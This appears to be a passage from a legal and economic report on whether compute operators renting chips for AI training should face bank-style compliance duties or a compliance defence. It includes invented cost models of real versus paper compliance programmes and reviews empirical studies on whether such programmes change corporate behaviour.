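| | Copyright safe harbor | Bank programme duty |
|---|---|---|
| Must the firm have a programme? | No, but without one it has no safe harbor | Yes |
| When can the firm be liable? | Only after a user infringes | As soon as its programme is inadequate |
| Who has to prove what? | The copyright owner proves liability; the provider proves that it implemented its policy | The government proves that the programme was inadequate and, for a crime, that the failure was wilful |
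| Who looks for violations? | Mostly copyright owners, who notify the provider | The bank, with regulators checking its work |

Suppose a country had adopted the bank design before the operator in the running example rented out its 4,000 chips. A regulator could have fined the operator for never reviewing its usage data, even if all its customers were honest. But if the operator had a sound programme that still failed to catch the customer, it would have committed no offence and would need no defence. Under a version of the copyright design that imposed real liability, nobody could act against the operator until the customer broke the law. The operator would then have to prove that it had implemented its policy.

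How violations are detected may matter more than who bears the burden of proof. Music companies can watch file-sharing networks from outside, trace a download to a particular connection and send a notice. But nobody outside the data centre could have seen the customer's training run. If operators had to act only when they received a notice, most would never receive one. Money laundering is also hard to detect from outside, because launderers hide it and their victims seldom know which bank held the money, so the law requires banks to look for it themselves. In this respect, a compute operator is much more like a bank than an internet provider such as Cox.

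A compute operator also has better information than Cox did. Cox knew which account a notice referred to but not which member of the household had copied the song, and it could not directly control what subscribers did online. The operator in the example had one reseller with one customer on a known set of chips, and its billing meters recorded how heavily that customer used them.

### When lawful customers lose service

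Heavy liability for what customers do can also make a firm too cautious. Suppose a money-transfer business earns a bank $20,000 a year. The bank thinks there is a 1-in-200 chance that criminals will use the account in a way that costs it $10 million in fines and legal fees. The expected loss is $50,000, so the bank closes the account, although the business is very probably honest. The same calculation applies to every similar business, so the bank may drop them all without examining any.

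Bankers use the term de-risking for dropping customers who might expose the bank to legal liability. The usual examples are money-transfer firms, charities that work in war zones and small banks in poor countries. Some of their lawful payments then move to cash couriers and informal brokers, where no bank monitors them, so de-risking can make laundering harder to detect. It is hard to tell how much de-risking the law causes, because many of these customers were barely profitable anyway.

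Cox and TD Bank did the opposite and kept customers they should have dropped. TD Bank allowed more than $5 billion in transactions through accounts it had already decided to close. Weighing revenue against the risk of a penalty can explain both kinds of behaviour. A company keeps a suspicious customer if it values the revenue and doubts it will be punished, and drops an innocent one if the revenue is small and the possible penalty is severe. Raising the penalty therefore makes companies less likely to keep suspicious customers but more likely to drop innocent ones.

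One remedy is to punish only serious failures. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that a bank with a properly established programme should generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's leaders had described a similar approach as early as 2014, but the proposal would write it into the rules for the first time. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse. This would bring the bank duty closer to a safe harbor, and a bank that trusted the rule would have less reason to fear one bad customer among many good ones. It would not have protected TD Bank, because leaving 92 per cent of transaction volume unmonitored is a systemic failure on any definition.

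Section 512 of the Copyright Act shields a provider that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. By itself, this encourages providers to remove too much. To offset this for stored files, Congress required the provider to tell the user about the removal and allowed the user to object under penalty of perjury. To keep its protection from the user's claims, the provider must then restore the file within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false complaint is liable for the damage it causes. A subscriber who loses a whole connection has no similar right to object, because the procedure covers only stored files.

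If Cox cuts off one infringer, it can also cut off many people who did nothing wrong, because everyone in a household, coffee shop or college dormitory ordinarily shares one internet address. Cox also serves hospitals, military bases and smaller internet companies that resell its service to thousands of people. If the billion-dollar verdict had stood, providers would have had a strong reason to disconnect some of these customers over accusations that no court had tested.

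A compute operator that feared liability would probably turn away its resellers first, because it knows least about the people behind them. It might next turn away young companies with no track record, foreign universities, and hospitals whose privacy rules prevent the operator from seeing what they run. These customers may have nowhere else to go, since few firms can supply thousands of advanced chips at once. If those firms all made the same decision, a lawful developer with a valid AI licence could still find that nobody will rent to it. The largest AI companies would hardly be affected, because they own data centres.

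## How a compliance defence changes a firm's incentives

Cox and TD Bank kept suspicious customers as long as that was cheaper than dropping them. Legal economists have spent decades working out which liability rules make it cheaper for a firm to look for wrongdoing than to ignore it. Their models usually assume that a firm picks whatever costs it least. This assumption leaves out a good deal about real companies, but the models give a fairly exact account of when a compliance defence helps and how much depends on the judge.

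### Firms as gatekeepers

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should punish people who could have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor were its main beneficiaries. A gatekeeper is a private party that can disrupt misconduct by withholding its cooperation. An accountant can refuse to approve a fraudulent client's accounts, and a compute operator can refuse to rent out chips.

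Punishing the gatekeeper is most useful when punishing the wrongdoer doesn't work. The customer in the running example might be a company with no assets, so a fine wouldn't deter it. The operator has assets and is easier to find.

Kraakman (1998) noted in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that the strategy depends heavily on how easily wrongdoers can get round an honest gatekeeper by going to another. Compute has so few suppliers that an unlicensed developer would find this harder than, say, a money launderer choosing a bank, but the developer would still need only one careless operator.

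### Monitoring that produces evidence

Under strict liability, monitoring lowers a firm's expected fines by deterring some violations, but raises them by making the authorities more likely to learn about the violations that still happen. They can demand the firm's records, or an employee can tell them what the firm has found. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that a firm may monitor too little, or not at all, because it would be collecting evidence against itself.

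Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a firm with many agents. If the firm doesn't monitor them, five agents break the law and the authorities catch one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three break the law, but the authorities catch half of them, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore doesn't monitor, and raising the fine gives it more reason not to.

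In a milder version, monitoring cuts the number of violations from five to two and raises the detection rate from one in five to one in three. The expected number of fines falls from one to two-thirds, so monitoring saves the firm a third of a fine. The standard economic rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that on average the firm pays for the damage it causes. At a detection rate of one in three, the fine is three times the harm from a violation. Monitoring then saves the firm only as much as the harm from one violation, although it prevents three. The fine would have to be nine times the harm for the firm's saving to match the public benefit, and a fine that large would make the firm overspend on other precautions and cut back on lawful business.

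Arlen and Kraakman separate preventive measures, which make a violation harder without making it easier to detect, from policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting. Strict liability works well for prevention, since the firm usually knows better than a court which measures are worth the money. But it can discourage policing, which may uncover evidence that could be used against the firm. An operator that refuses to rent large clusters to unknown companies is mainly preventing violations, while one that reads its usage meters is policing.

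Policing also has a credibility problem. Customers can't see whether an operator reads its meters, so the operator could announce weekly reviews and never carry them out. In the first example, suppose the agents believe the firm's announcement and only three break the law. The firm then expects to pay 0.6 of a fine if it doesn't monitor, and 1.5 fines plus the cost of monitoring if it does. Agents who understand this have no reason to believe the announcement.

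A compliance defence can protect a firm that monitors properly from liability for what it finds, so the evidence it gathers no longer hurts the firm. The defence also gives the firm a reason to carry out the reviews it announced, because without them it loses the defence. Both effects assume that a court can later establish what the firm did.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a compute operator faces a $2 billion fine if a customer carries out an unlicensed training run on its chips. Without a real compliance programme, the chance of a violation is 2 per cent a year, and the authorities detect half of all violations. A real programme costs $12 million a year, cuts the yearly chance of a violation to 0.5 per cent and raises the detection rate to 90 per cent. A paper programme, with manuals and training records but no working controls, costs $2 million a year and changes neither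 the chance of a violation nor the detection rate.

With no programme, the expected fine is 0.02 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $20 million. With a real programme, it is 0.005 × 0.9 × $2 billion, or $9 million. In the table, *a* is the chance that a judge accepts a paper programme as adequate, and the chance for a real one is 90 per cent.

| Programme | Its cost | Expected fine, strict liability | Total, strict liability | Total, with a defence |
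|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Paper | $2m | $20m | $22m | $2m + $20m × (1 − *a*) |
| Real | $12m | $9m | $21m | $12.9m |

Under strict liability, the operator does nothing because the real programme would raise the detection rate. If the programme left that rate at half, the expected fine would be $5 million and the total cost $17 million, and the operator would buy the programme.

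If each violation does, for example, $1 billion of harm, the $2 billion fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. The public then loses from the operator's decision, because the real programme it turns down would prevent $15 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $12 million.

The defence reduces the cost of the real programme to $12.9 million: $12 million to run it plus a tenth of the $9 million expected fine. This is well below the cost of doing nothing, but the operator could also adopt a paper programme. If judges accept paper programmes 20 per cent of the time, one costs $18 million and the operator chooses the real programme. At 60 per cent, the cost falls to $10 million and the operator chooses paper. The two programmes cost the same when the acceptance rate, *a*, is 45.5 per cent.

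Above that point, the defence is worse than strict liability alone. There are as many violations, but the operator escapes most of the fines and spends $2 million a year on documents. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer 1999) explains how corporate criminal law developed through the shifting of risk between companies and their agents. This operator has bought just enough compliance to shift its own risk.

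### How accurate the judge has to be

The same comparison works for any figures. Let C<sub>R</sub> and C<sub>P</sub> be the costs of a real and a paper programme, and let *r* and *a* be the chances that a judge accepts each one. L<sub>0</sub> is the expected fine under strict liability without a real programme, and L<sub>1</sub> is the expected fine with one. The real programme is cheaper than the paper one if

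C<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *r*)L<sub>1</sub> < C<sub>P</sub> + (1 − *a*)L<sub>0</sub>

which rearranges to

*a* < 1 − [C<sub>R</sub> − C<sub>P</sub> + (1 − *r*)L<sub>1</sub>] / L<sub>0</sub>

The real programme must also cost less than doing nothing, so C<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *r*)L<sub>1</sub> has to be less than L<sub>0</sub>. In the example, the limit on *a* is 1 − (10 + 0.9)/20, or 45.5 per cent.

A larger fine raises this limit, because the extra $10 million for a real programme is smaller relative to the fine. Only the fine varies in the table.

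| Fine | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of a real programme | Real programme is cheapest if *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10m | $12.5m | never |
| $1.5 billion | $15m | $12.7m | 28.8% |
| $2 billion | $20m | $12.9m | 45.5% |
| $4 billion | $40m | $13.8m | 70.5% |
| $10 billion | $100m | $16.5m | 85.5% |

How well a judge distinguishes real compliance programmes from paper ones matters more than how lenient the judge is. At a $2 billion fine, a judge who accepts every real programme must still reject at least half of the paper ones to make a real programme the operator's cheapest choice. If the judge accepts both kinds at the same rate, a real programme is never the cheapest. A paper programme is cheaper when that rate is high, and the operator may as well do nothing when it is very low.

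Operators with paper programmes also have more reason than those with real ones to pay for things that might impress a judge, such as polished manuals and outside certificates. A five-percentage-point increase in the chance that the judge accepts the defence is worth $1 million a year to an operator with a paper programme, but only $450,000 to one with a real programme, because the second expects fewer fines. How often manuals and certificates persuade judges is an empirical question.

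The example also ignores the profit an operator loses when a real programme leads it to turn some customers away. If that loss is $3 million a year, the limit on *a* falls from 45.5 to 30.5 per cent.

### Fines that exceed what a firm can pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns, so an operator with $500 million in assets will treat a $2 billion fine as a $500 million one. Its expected loss from doing nothing is then $5 million a year, and it will not spend $12 million to avoid that, however accurate the judge is. A larger company could exploit this by renting out its chips through a subsidiary that owns very little.

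Arlen and Kraakman cite the economist Mark Cohen's finding that 35.7 per cent of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had caused. Nearly all firms convicted in the mid-1980s were closely held, so the figure has little relevance to the largest cloud companies and more to resellers and small operators.

A defence helps somewhat here. In the invented example, an operator under strict liability runs a real programme only if the fine is above about $2.18 billion. If judges accept 90 per cent of real programmes as a defence and reject nearly all paper ones, a fine of about $1.26 billion is enough. An operator worth $1.5 billion might therefore run a real programme if the defence were available, but not under strict liability.

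For firms with fewer assets, Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government inspect monitoring programmes before anything goes wrong and penalise defects separately. A firm that a violation would bankrupt anyway has no reason to fear a further penalty for poor monitoring. But if annual inspections could reliably detect a missing or sham programme, even a $15 million penalty would persuade the operator with $500 million in assets to pay for a real one. American banks already have a duty of this kind, although TD Bank's regulators were slow to enforce it.

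Very large harms are harder to deal with. Suppose an unlicensed run led to a disaster costing $100 billion. At a 50 per cent detection rate, the fine should be $200 billion, which hardly any company could pay. Suppose also that an operator with $5 billion in assets already has a real programme, and that one more precaution, costing $1 million a year, would cut the chance of a violation from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. The operator would buy it under strict liability, where it would save $4.5 million in expected fines, but not with the defence, where it would save only $450,000.

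A full defence thus removes most of a firm's reason to do more than the court requires. That may be acceptable for small bribes, where missing a useful precaution does little harm. When the possible harm is far larger than any fine, the legal standard has to include nearly every precaution worth taking, since operators have little reason to add others. Even strict liability would fall far short in this example, because the operator would refuse to spend $5 million on a precaution worth $100 million to everyone else.

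### Combining a duty with strict liability

A full defence also lets a firm expand a risky business without paying for the risk. If an operator doubles its sales through resellers and checks every reseller to the required standard, violations may double, but the defence still covers each one. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that only strict liability makes a firm consider the full social cost of how much business it does, and that only a duty to police overcomes the bluffing problem reliably. Most intentional wrongdoing therefore calls for a mixture of the two.

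One option is to keep strict liability but bar prosecutors from using what a firm's own monitoring uncovers. In theory, the firm could then monitor without fear that the findings would be used against it. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that firms would trust this protection, because prosecutors would have to ignore even their knowledge that a violation had happened and build the case from evidence obtained independently of the firm's monitoring.

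Another option is to lower the fine as detection improves. If a violation causes $1 billion of harm and the authorities detect 90 per cent of the operator's violations, the fine would be $1.11 billion instead of $2 billion. A real programme would then cost the operator $17 million in total, against $20 million for doing nothing. The court would have to estimate the chance of detection rather than decide whether the programme was adequate, but a convincing sham could mislead it about the chance of detection too. The operator would also have no reason to report a violation that the authorities might never find.

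Arlen and Kraakman prefer a "composite" regime, in which every firm pays for a violation but a firm that monitored, investigated and reported properly pays less. Suppose the reduced fine is $1.11 billion and the full fine is $2 billion. If judges are as accurate about real programmes as before, the operator chooses a real programme when *a* is below about 52 per cent, compared with 45.5 per cent under a full defence. An operator with a paper programme has more violations, so the reduced fine costs it more on average, which makes the sham a little less attractive.

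The full fine may need to be higher still to make reporting worthwhile. If the operator finds a violation that the authorities have a 40 per cent chance of discovering anyway, reporting it costs $1.11 billion. Staying silent costs 40 per cent of $2 billion on average, or $800 million, so the operator stays silent. Raising the full fine to about $2.78 billion makes the two costs equal. It also raises the limit on *a* to about 72 per cent, provided the operator can pay.

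The American sentencing guidelines are broadly a composite regime, since an effective programme reduces the fine but does not remove it. Arlen and Kraakman nevertheless thought the guidelines gave firms too little reason to monitor, investigate and report. They also warned against making the whole reduction depend on meeting every duty, because a firm that expects its staff to conceal violations may conclude that it will never qualify and stop monitoring too. Separate reductions for monitoring and reporting would avoid this.

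*Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) proposes making gatekeepers in securities markets, such as accountants and investment banks, strictly liable when a client pays damages for fraud. In exchange, gatekeepers could limit their liability to a percentage of those damages, agreed and disclosed beforehand. Diligence would be no defence, so judges would not have to tell a real compliance programme from a sham. The idea transfers poorly to compute, because investors can avoid a share issue whose gatekeepers accept liability for only a small percentage, while the people an unlicensed model might harm have no say in which operator hosted it.

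### Objections to the models

Some economists oppose any inquiry into a firm's precautions. According to Kraakman's survey, Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes argue that judges will make mistakes and that firms will end up paying more than the harm they cause. Kraakman replies that legislators can lower the reduced fine to compensate. That corrects the average amount firms pay, but it doesn't help judges recognise a sham compliance programme.

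The assumption that firms minimise their costs is more doubtful. In the invented example, an operator with no programme would expect a detected violation about once a century. A manager who cancels the $12 million programme improves the accounts every year and will probably have retired before the firm is fined. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of prevention and don't directly pay the fine. They argue that this weakens every form of corporate liability without changing which form is best, and that penalties or rewards for individuals may be needed to compensate. The claim that it doesn't change which form is best seems hasty for a defence that depends on documents, since a manager who plans only a few years ahead will find the $2 million programme especially attractive.

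Arlen has since moved away from a purely financial account of deterrence. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that the law also works by expressing condemnation and setting social and ethical norms, and that both depend on the government reliably detecting wrongdoing. Their full article, *Battle for our Souls* (2023), draws on psychological evidence that people care about others, make most decisions intuitively and respond to the environment their employer creates. It still calls for corporate liability that removes the expected profit from misconduct and leads companies to detect and report it and to cooperate. A defence that depends only on having a good programme can fail to do either, because the company may keep its profit and need not report anything.

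Another weakness is that the figures are invented. Nobody knows how often customers would attempt unlicensed training runs or how much a programme would reduce the rate, because no licensing regime exists from which to collect the data. The 45.5 per cent limit comes from these figures and is not a target for judges. The direction of each effect does carry over to other figures. For example, with a larger fine or a cheaper real programme, the defence can still work despite more mistakes.

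Finally, reporting is more complicated for a gatekeeper than the models suggest. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch 2017) examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels under which gatekeepers would report suspicious clients to a regulator in return for immunity. If the immunity is narrow, an investment bank that reports a client must still investigate it thoroughly, and the report is evidence that the bank had seen warning signs. If the immunity is broad, the bank can report the client, stop investigating and carry on with the deal. Tuch still supports the proposal, partly because a duty to report mere suspicions makes it harder for gatekeepers to ignore signs of wrongdoing. A compute operator would face the same choice when its meters first suggested that a customer was training a model. With broad immunity, it could send the regulator a short report and let the customer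 continue.

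## What studies show about paper compliance

A firm that cares only about its own liability will buy the cheapest compliance programme a court will accept. Two American law professors have argued that many firms do roughly this and that the law encourages it.

Laufer compared buying compliance to buying insurance. A firm with no programme pays for its employees' crimes and a firm with a lavish one overspends, so the cheapest choice is to spend just enough to persuade prosecutors to blame the employee instead of the firm. Once a firm has this protection, it has less reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard. Laufer thought the danger was greatest at firms that spend the bare minimum, because their senior managers can tolerate or quietly encourage misconduct at little risk to the firm.

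Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, added that courts can't easily spot such firms, because the outward signs of a good programme are easy to copy and it is hard to judge after an offence whether the programme ever worked. Firms that profit from breaking the law are therefore punished too lightly. Honest firms lose too, because they have to buy the same manuals and courses or risk looking careless. Krawiec accepted that most managers probably do want their firms to obey the law, but the argument depends only on courts rewarding the visible parts of a programme.

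The argument about paper compliance rests on two factual claims, that programmes do little to change conduct and that courts give credit for them anyway. Evidence for the first was thin in 2003, when Krawiec could find only three large studies of programmes like the one in the American sentencing guidelines. One compared the conduct codes of 485 companies with the cases that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. Another, by Marie McKendall and colleagues, looked at violations of workplace safety law. Companies with more of the recommended elements had no fewer violations overall, and had more wilful and repeated ones. McKendall's team suspected that some companies were using their programmes to hide managers' involvement. Companies with serious safety problems may also have built programmes in response to them.

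Interviews gave a similar impression. One researcher spoke to 57 employees at four large Canadian companies for about an hour each, and hardly any could name a time when the company's ethics code had changed what they did. Some had never consulted it. But a code might work by keeping employees from even considering certain conduct, such as bribery, and they would not remember that effect.

Krawiec's review found no good evidence that compliance programmes worked, but it did not show that they failed. Researchers have since tested both claims more thoroughly, mostly in employment law.

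### The harassment defence

The US Supreme Court created a compliance defence in 1998 for employers whose supervisors sexually harass employees, in Faragher v. City of Boca Raton and Burlington Industries v. Ellerth. If the supervisor also fires or demotes the employee, or takes a similar step, the employer is liable and has no defence. If not, the employer can escape liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm.

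The second condition has no counterpart in the UK Bribery Act. It can have the perverse effect that a complaint procedure employees are afraid to use protects the employer better than one they trust, unless the judge considers why they were afraid.

The Supreme Court said that an employer does not always need a written policy, and it never said that having one is enough. Krawiec describes how many lower courts simplified this standard. In one case, a state agency won as a matter of law because it had a policy, a two-hour training session and a complaint procedure that the employee had not used. In another, an employer with no specific harassment policy lost the defence just as automatically. In a third, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the employer did not "know" about the harassment because its policy told employees to complain elsewhere. A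 compute operator might try the same argument if an engineer told the sales team about a suspicious customer instead of writing to the compliance department.

Most employers already had these programmes when the Court ruled. According to Kalev (2020), 95 per cent of American companies had grievance procedures for harassment by 1997 and 75 per cent had mandatory training. The Court endorsed these programmes when hardly anyone had checked whether they reduced harassment.

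### What judges looked at

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated the employer's policies, offices and procedures. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge took a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without asking whether the policy worked or despite strong signs that it didn't.

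Deference became more common over time. It appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something the judges could not observe, such as the employer's motive.

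Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, describe a New York case in which a woman said her supervisor had harassed her and the employer relied on its harassment policy. Under the policy, she was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and she was not promised protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, explaining that "any reasonable policy will do".

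Krieger and colleagues then looked at who won in the same 1,024 opinions, and found that employees won at least part of the case 43 per cent of the time. An employee's odds of winning were about two-thirds lower for each policy that a judge accepted without real scrutiny, and about 70 per cent lower for each policy that a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as an examined one, and judges accepted nearly twice as many policies unexamined as they examined and approved. Liberal judges usually favoured employees more than conservative judges did, but this difference disappeared when judges deferred to several policies.

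The main weakness is that a judge may decide the case first and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern among opinions by the same judge, so it isn't due only to some judges being both deferential and friendly to employers. The pattern also held when employers asked to win without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. These checks help, but a judge who finds a claim hopeless for other reasons may still not bother to examine the policy.

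The students also had no way of knowing which policies worked in practice, so the results can't show whether judges accept paper programmes less than 45.5 per cent of the time, the limit in the invented example. They suggest that a judge who looks only at the documents will accept real and paper programmes at similar rates.

More encouragingly, judges deferred less in harassment cases, where the law made the employer's procedures directly relevant, than in cases about motive. They may look harder at a programme when its adequacy is the legal question, as it is under the Bribery Act. However, the sample ended only a year after the 1998 rulings, so it shows little about how judges applied the new defence.

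### Whether harassment programmes reduced harassment

American federal employees answered surveys about harassment in 1980, 1987 and 1994. Hardly any had received training in 1980, but three-quarters had by 1987, and by 1994 four-fifths knew how to file a complaint. The share of women who said they had been harassed in the previous two years was 42 per cent in both 1980 and 1987, and 44 per cent in 1994. Training may still have reduced harassment, because it also teaches people to recognise it, and women may have reported incidents in the 1994 survey that they would have overlooked in 1980.

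Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring changes in women's presence in management. Women often leave their jobs after harassment, so a programme that reduces it should leave a firm with more women managers. They asked 805 private employers when each had adopted its programmes, and matched the answers with annual federal data on who held management jobs between 1971 and 2002. They could then compare each workplace before and after a programme began, while allowing for other policies and trends in its state and industry.

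Training for managers worked best. The shares of white, black and Asian-American women in management rose after it began. Training for all employees had no such benefit, and the share of white women in management fell. A court working from a checklist would count either as training, but their contents differ. Manager training treats trainees as allies and teaches them to notice harassment and step in. Employee training usually treats them as suspects and lists forbidden acts and punishments.

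In workplaces where women held less than 6.7 per cent of management jobs, the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women managers fell after the employer created a grievance procedure. Where women held more than 37.5 per cent of management jobs, the shares of black and Asian-American women did not fall, and the share of Hispanic women rose. The declines fit the results of a survey of federal workers, in which 66 per cent of the women who had filed complaints said they had faced retaliation.

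Dobbin and Kalev's summary of this is that grievance procedures reduce the number of women managers. This is a little too strong, because across all workplaces the fall was statistically clear only for Asian-American women. The more detailed results split three programmes by four groups of women and four levels of women in management. Two or three of those 48 estimates would look significant by chance alone. Employers also chose when to adopt a programme, and some may have done so because women were already leaving. The finding that the two kinds of training had different effects is less open to this objection, since an employer that was losing women could have adopted either.

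The number of women managers is also an indirect measure, because women leave or miss promotion for many reasons. Dobbin and Kalev checked whether manager training simply signalled that the employer favoured equality. If so, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, but it did not.

### Promises without penalties

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. All the association's members, about 180 firms in 2000, had to adopt it.

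In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program because it was prominent and had almost no means of enforcement. A board member of the industry association that ran it called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The program's codes listed functions that firms had to perform but set no limits on pollution. One code required continuing cuts in waste without specifying their size, so a firm could have complied by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year, and the association did not require outside checks. It had never expelled a member for falling short.

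King and Lenox compared the association's members with chemical firms outside it. Members did not reduce their pollution any faster and may have reduced it more slowly. Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Without a comparison group, the association could have pointed to its members' falling emissions as proof that Responsible Care worked.

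Membership was voluntary, which complicates the comparison. King and Lenox point out that dirty firms have a particular reason to join, because the programme makes them look like their cleaner competitors. If firms that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join, members might have lagged behind even though Responsible Care helped them a little. Even then, membership was a poor sign of a clean firm, and a court or regulator that relied on it would have made mistakes.

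The industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had since replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on clear and impartial evaluation, and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The American nuclear industry comes closer to this. Its association has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

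A later pollution study supports the point about outside pressure. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported on industrial plants covered by the US Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to self-policing. Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. This weakens the case for a compliance defence, since firms adopt programmes under the defence partly to avoid punishment. But a law that applies to every firm may feel less threatening than a warning aimed at one plant. And since the plants chose whether to commit, some of the difference may come from the kind of plant that volunteered.

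### Anti-corruption ratings and later allegations

The best evidence against the cosmetic-compliance thesis comes from research on bribery. In *Causes and Consequences of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*, Healy and Serafeim (2012) used Transparency International's ratings of what 480 corporations reported about their own efforts to prevent corruption. Because the ratings were based on self-reports, one might expect companies that write well to score well.

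Companies scored higher if they came from countries with little corruption and strong enforcement, worked in high-risk industries, had recently faced a corruption case, used a large audit firm or had a more independent board. Healy and Serafeim used these factors to predict each company's rating. Companies that scored lower than predicted later faced more corruption allegations in the media than the others did. The published version, *An Analysis of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts* (2016), reports the same finding. In a release from the American Accounting Association, Serafeim advised investors to pay attention to such disclosures, since most of the information behind the ratings is public.

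Readers could therefore learn something about a company's conduct from its documents. The documents may not have improved that conduct, because honest managers might both write a fuller policy and pay fewer bribes. A document that only helps to identify honest companies is still useful to a judge. But a high rating gave no company immunity from prosecution. If a good disclosure could win a court case, companies that pay bribes would have a much stronger reason to produce one, and judges might no longer be able to use the documents to tell them from honest companies.

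Media allegations are an imperfect measure too, since the press does not report most bribes. Other research on disclosure is less favourable. *Corporate Reporting on Corruption* (2015) analysed 933 sustainability reports and found that companies at greater risk of corruption reported less about it, whereas Healy and Serafeim found that companies in high-risk industries had higher disclosure scores. The two studies scored different documents in different ways, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

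Enforcement can also change how companies answer surveys. Cheng and Jandhyala used answers from up to 9,262 companies in 20 countries to compare how companies described the prevalence of bribery shortly before and after an American enforcement action against someone else. After an action, companies gave more socially acceptable answers, even if they were outside the reach of American law. A fall in reported bribery after a new law may therefore be partly due to companies answering less candidly.

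Sales figures are harder to adjust for appearances. *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017), by the economist Stefan Zeume, compares British companies with similar ones in continental Europe around the passage of the Bribery Act. The British companies' sales in countries with a reputation for corruption grew more slowly afterwards, and they expanded their subsidiary networks there less. This is consistent with Lord Gold's remark that some boards had stopped using agents. The findings suggest that the Act changed behaviour, though not necessarily through better procedures, since a company can also avoid bribery by staying away from places where officials ask for bribes. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the adequate-procedures defence from that of the offence, because Parliament introduced both in the same section.

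### Why completion rates mislead

Companies often report the share of employees who have completed their compliance training. Hui Chen, a former adviser to the US Justice Department on compliance, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School criticised this practice in a 2018 article, *Why Compliance Programs Fail*. A completion rate doesn't show whether employees learned anything or later acted on it.

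If a compute operator trains 200 employees to recognise unlicensed training runs and 196 finish the course, the completion rate is 98 per cent. But the four who skipped it may be the people who manage the reseller accounts. The rate also includes everyone who finished, even though some may have learned the wrong thing. In laboratory experiments that Dobbin and Kalev review, men who scored high on a "likely harasser" scale often scored higher still after training on forbidden behaviour.

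The operator could test the staff before the course and again six months later. Better still, it could train half its offices first and compare how often staff in each half report suspicious customers. That would show whether the course changed what people do, and it would add little cost because most large companies introduce training in stages anyway. Yet companies rarely make this comparison, perhaps partly because a negative result could be used against them in a later court case.

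Counting violations is an unreliable way to judge a programme because a good programme also finds more of them, so recorded violations can rise while actual ones fall. This may partly explain McKendall's safety results, and it may affect any study that relies on complaints or cases. Dobbin and Kalev avoided this problem by counting women managers, and King and Lenox by looking at pollution. A programme's own detection efforts don't affect these measures in the same way.

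### How much of this applies to compute

Programmes tended to do better when someone outside the firm checked results and could punish failure, and when they gave people something useful to do, as manager training did. They tended to do worse when firms assessed themselves, when complaining was dangerous for the complainant, and when the firm already had a bad record. None of these studies randomly assigned programmes to firms, so these conditions are plausible but unproven causes.

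The findings about staff training apply least well to compute operators, because they concern a firm's own employees and not its customers. Discrimination and harassment also have victims who know what happened to them and can sue. An unlicensed training run may have no identifiable victim, so the prosecutor might be the only person in court with a reason to challenge the operator's documents.

The research on judges probably applies better. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to decide something they couldn't observe, and most judges would find it hard to assess how an operator monitors thousands of chips. But the evidence comes from American employment cases more than 25 years old. A specialist regulator, or a judge with a competent expert witness, might examine the monitoring much more closely.

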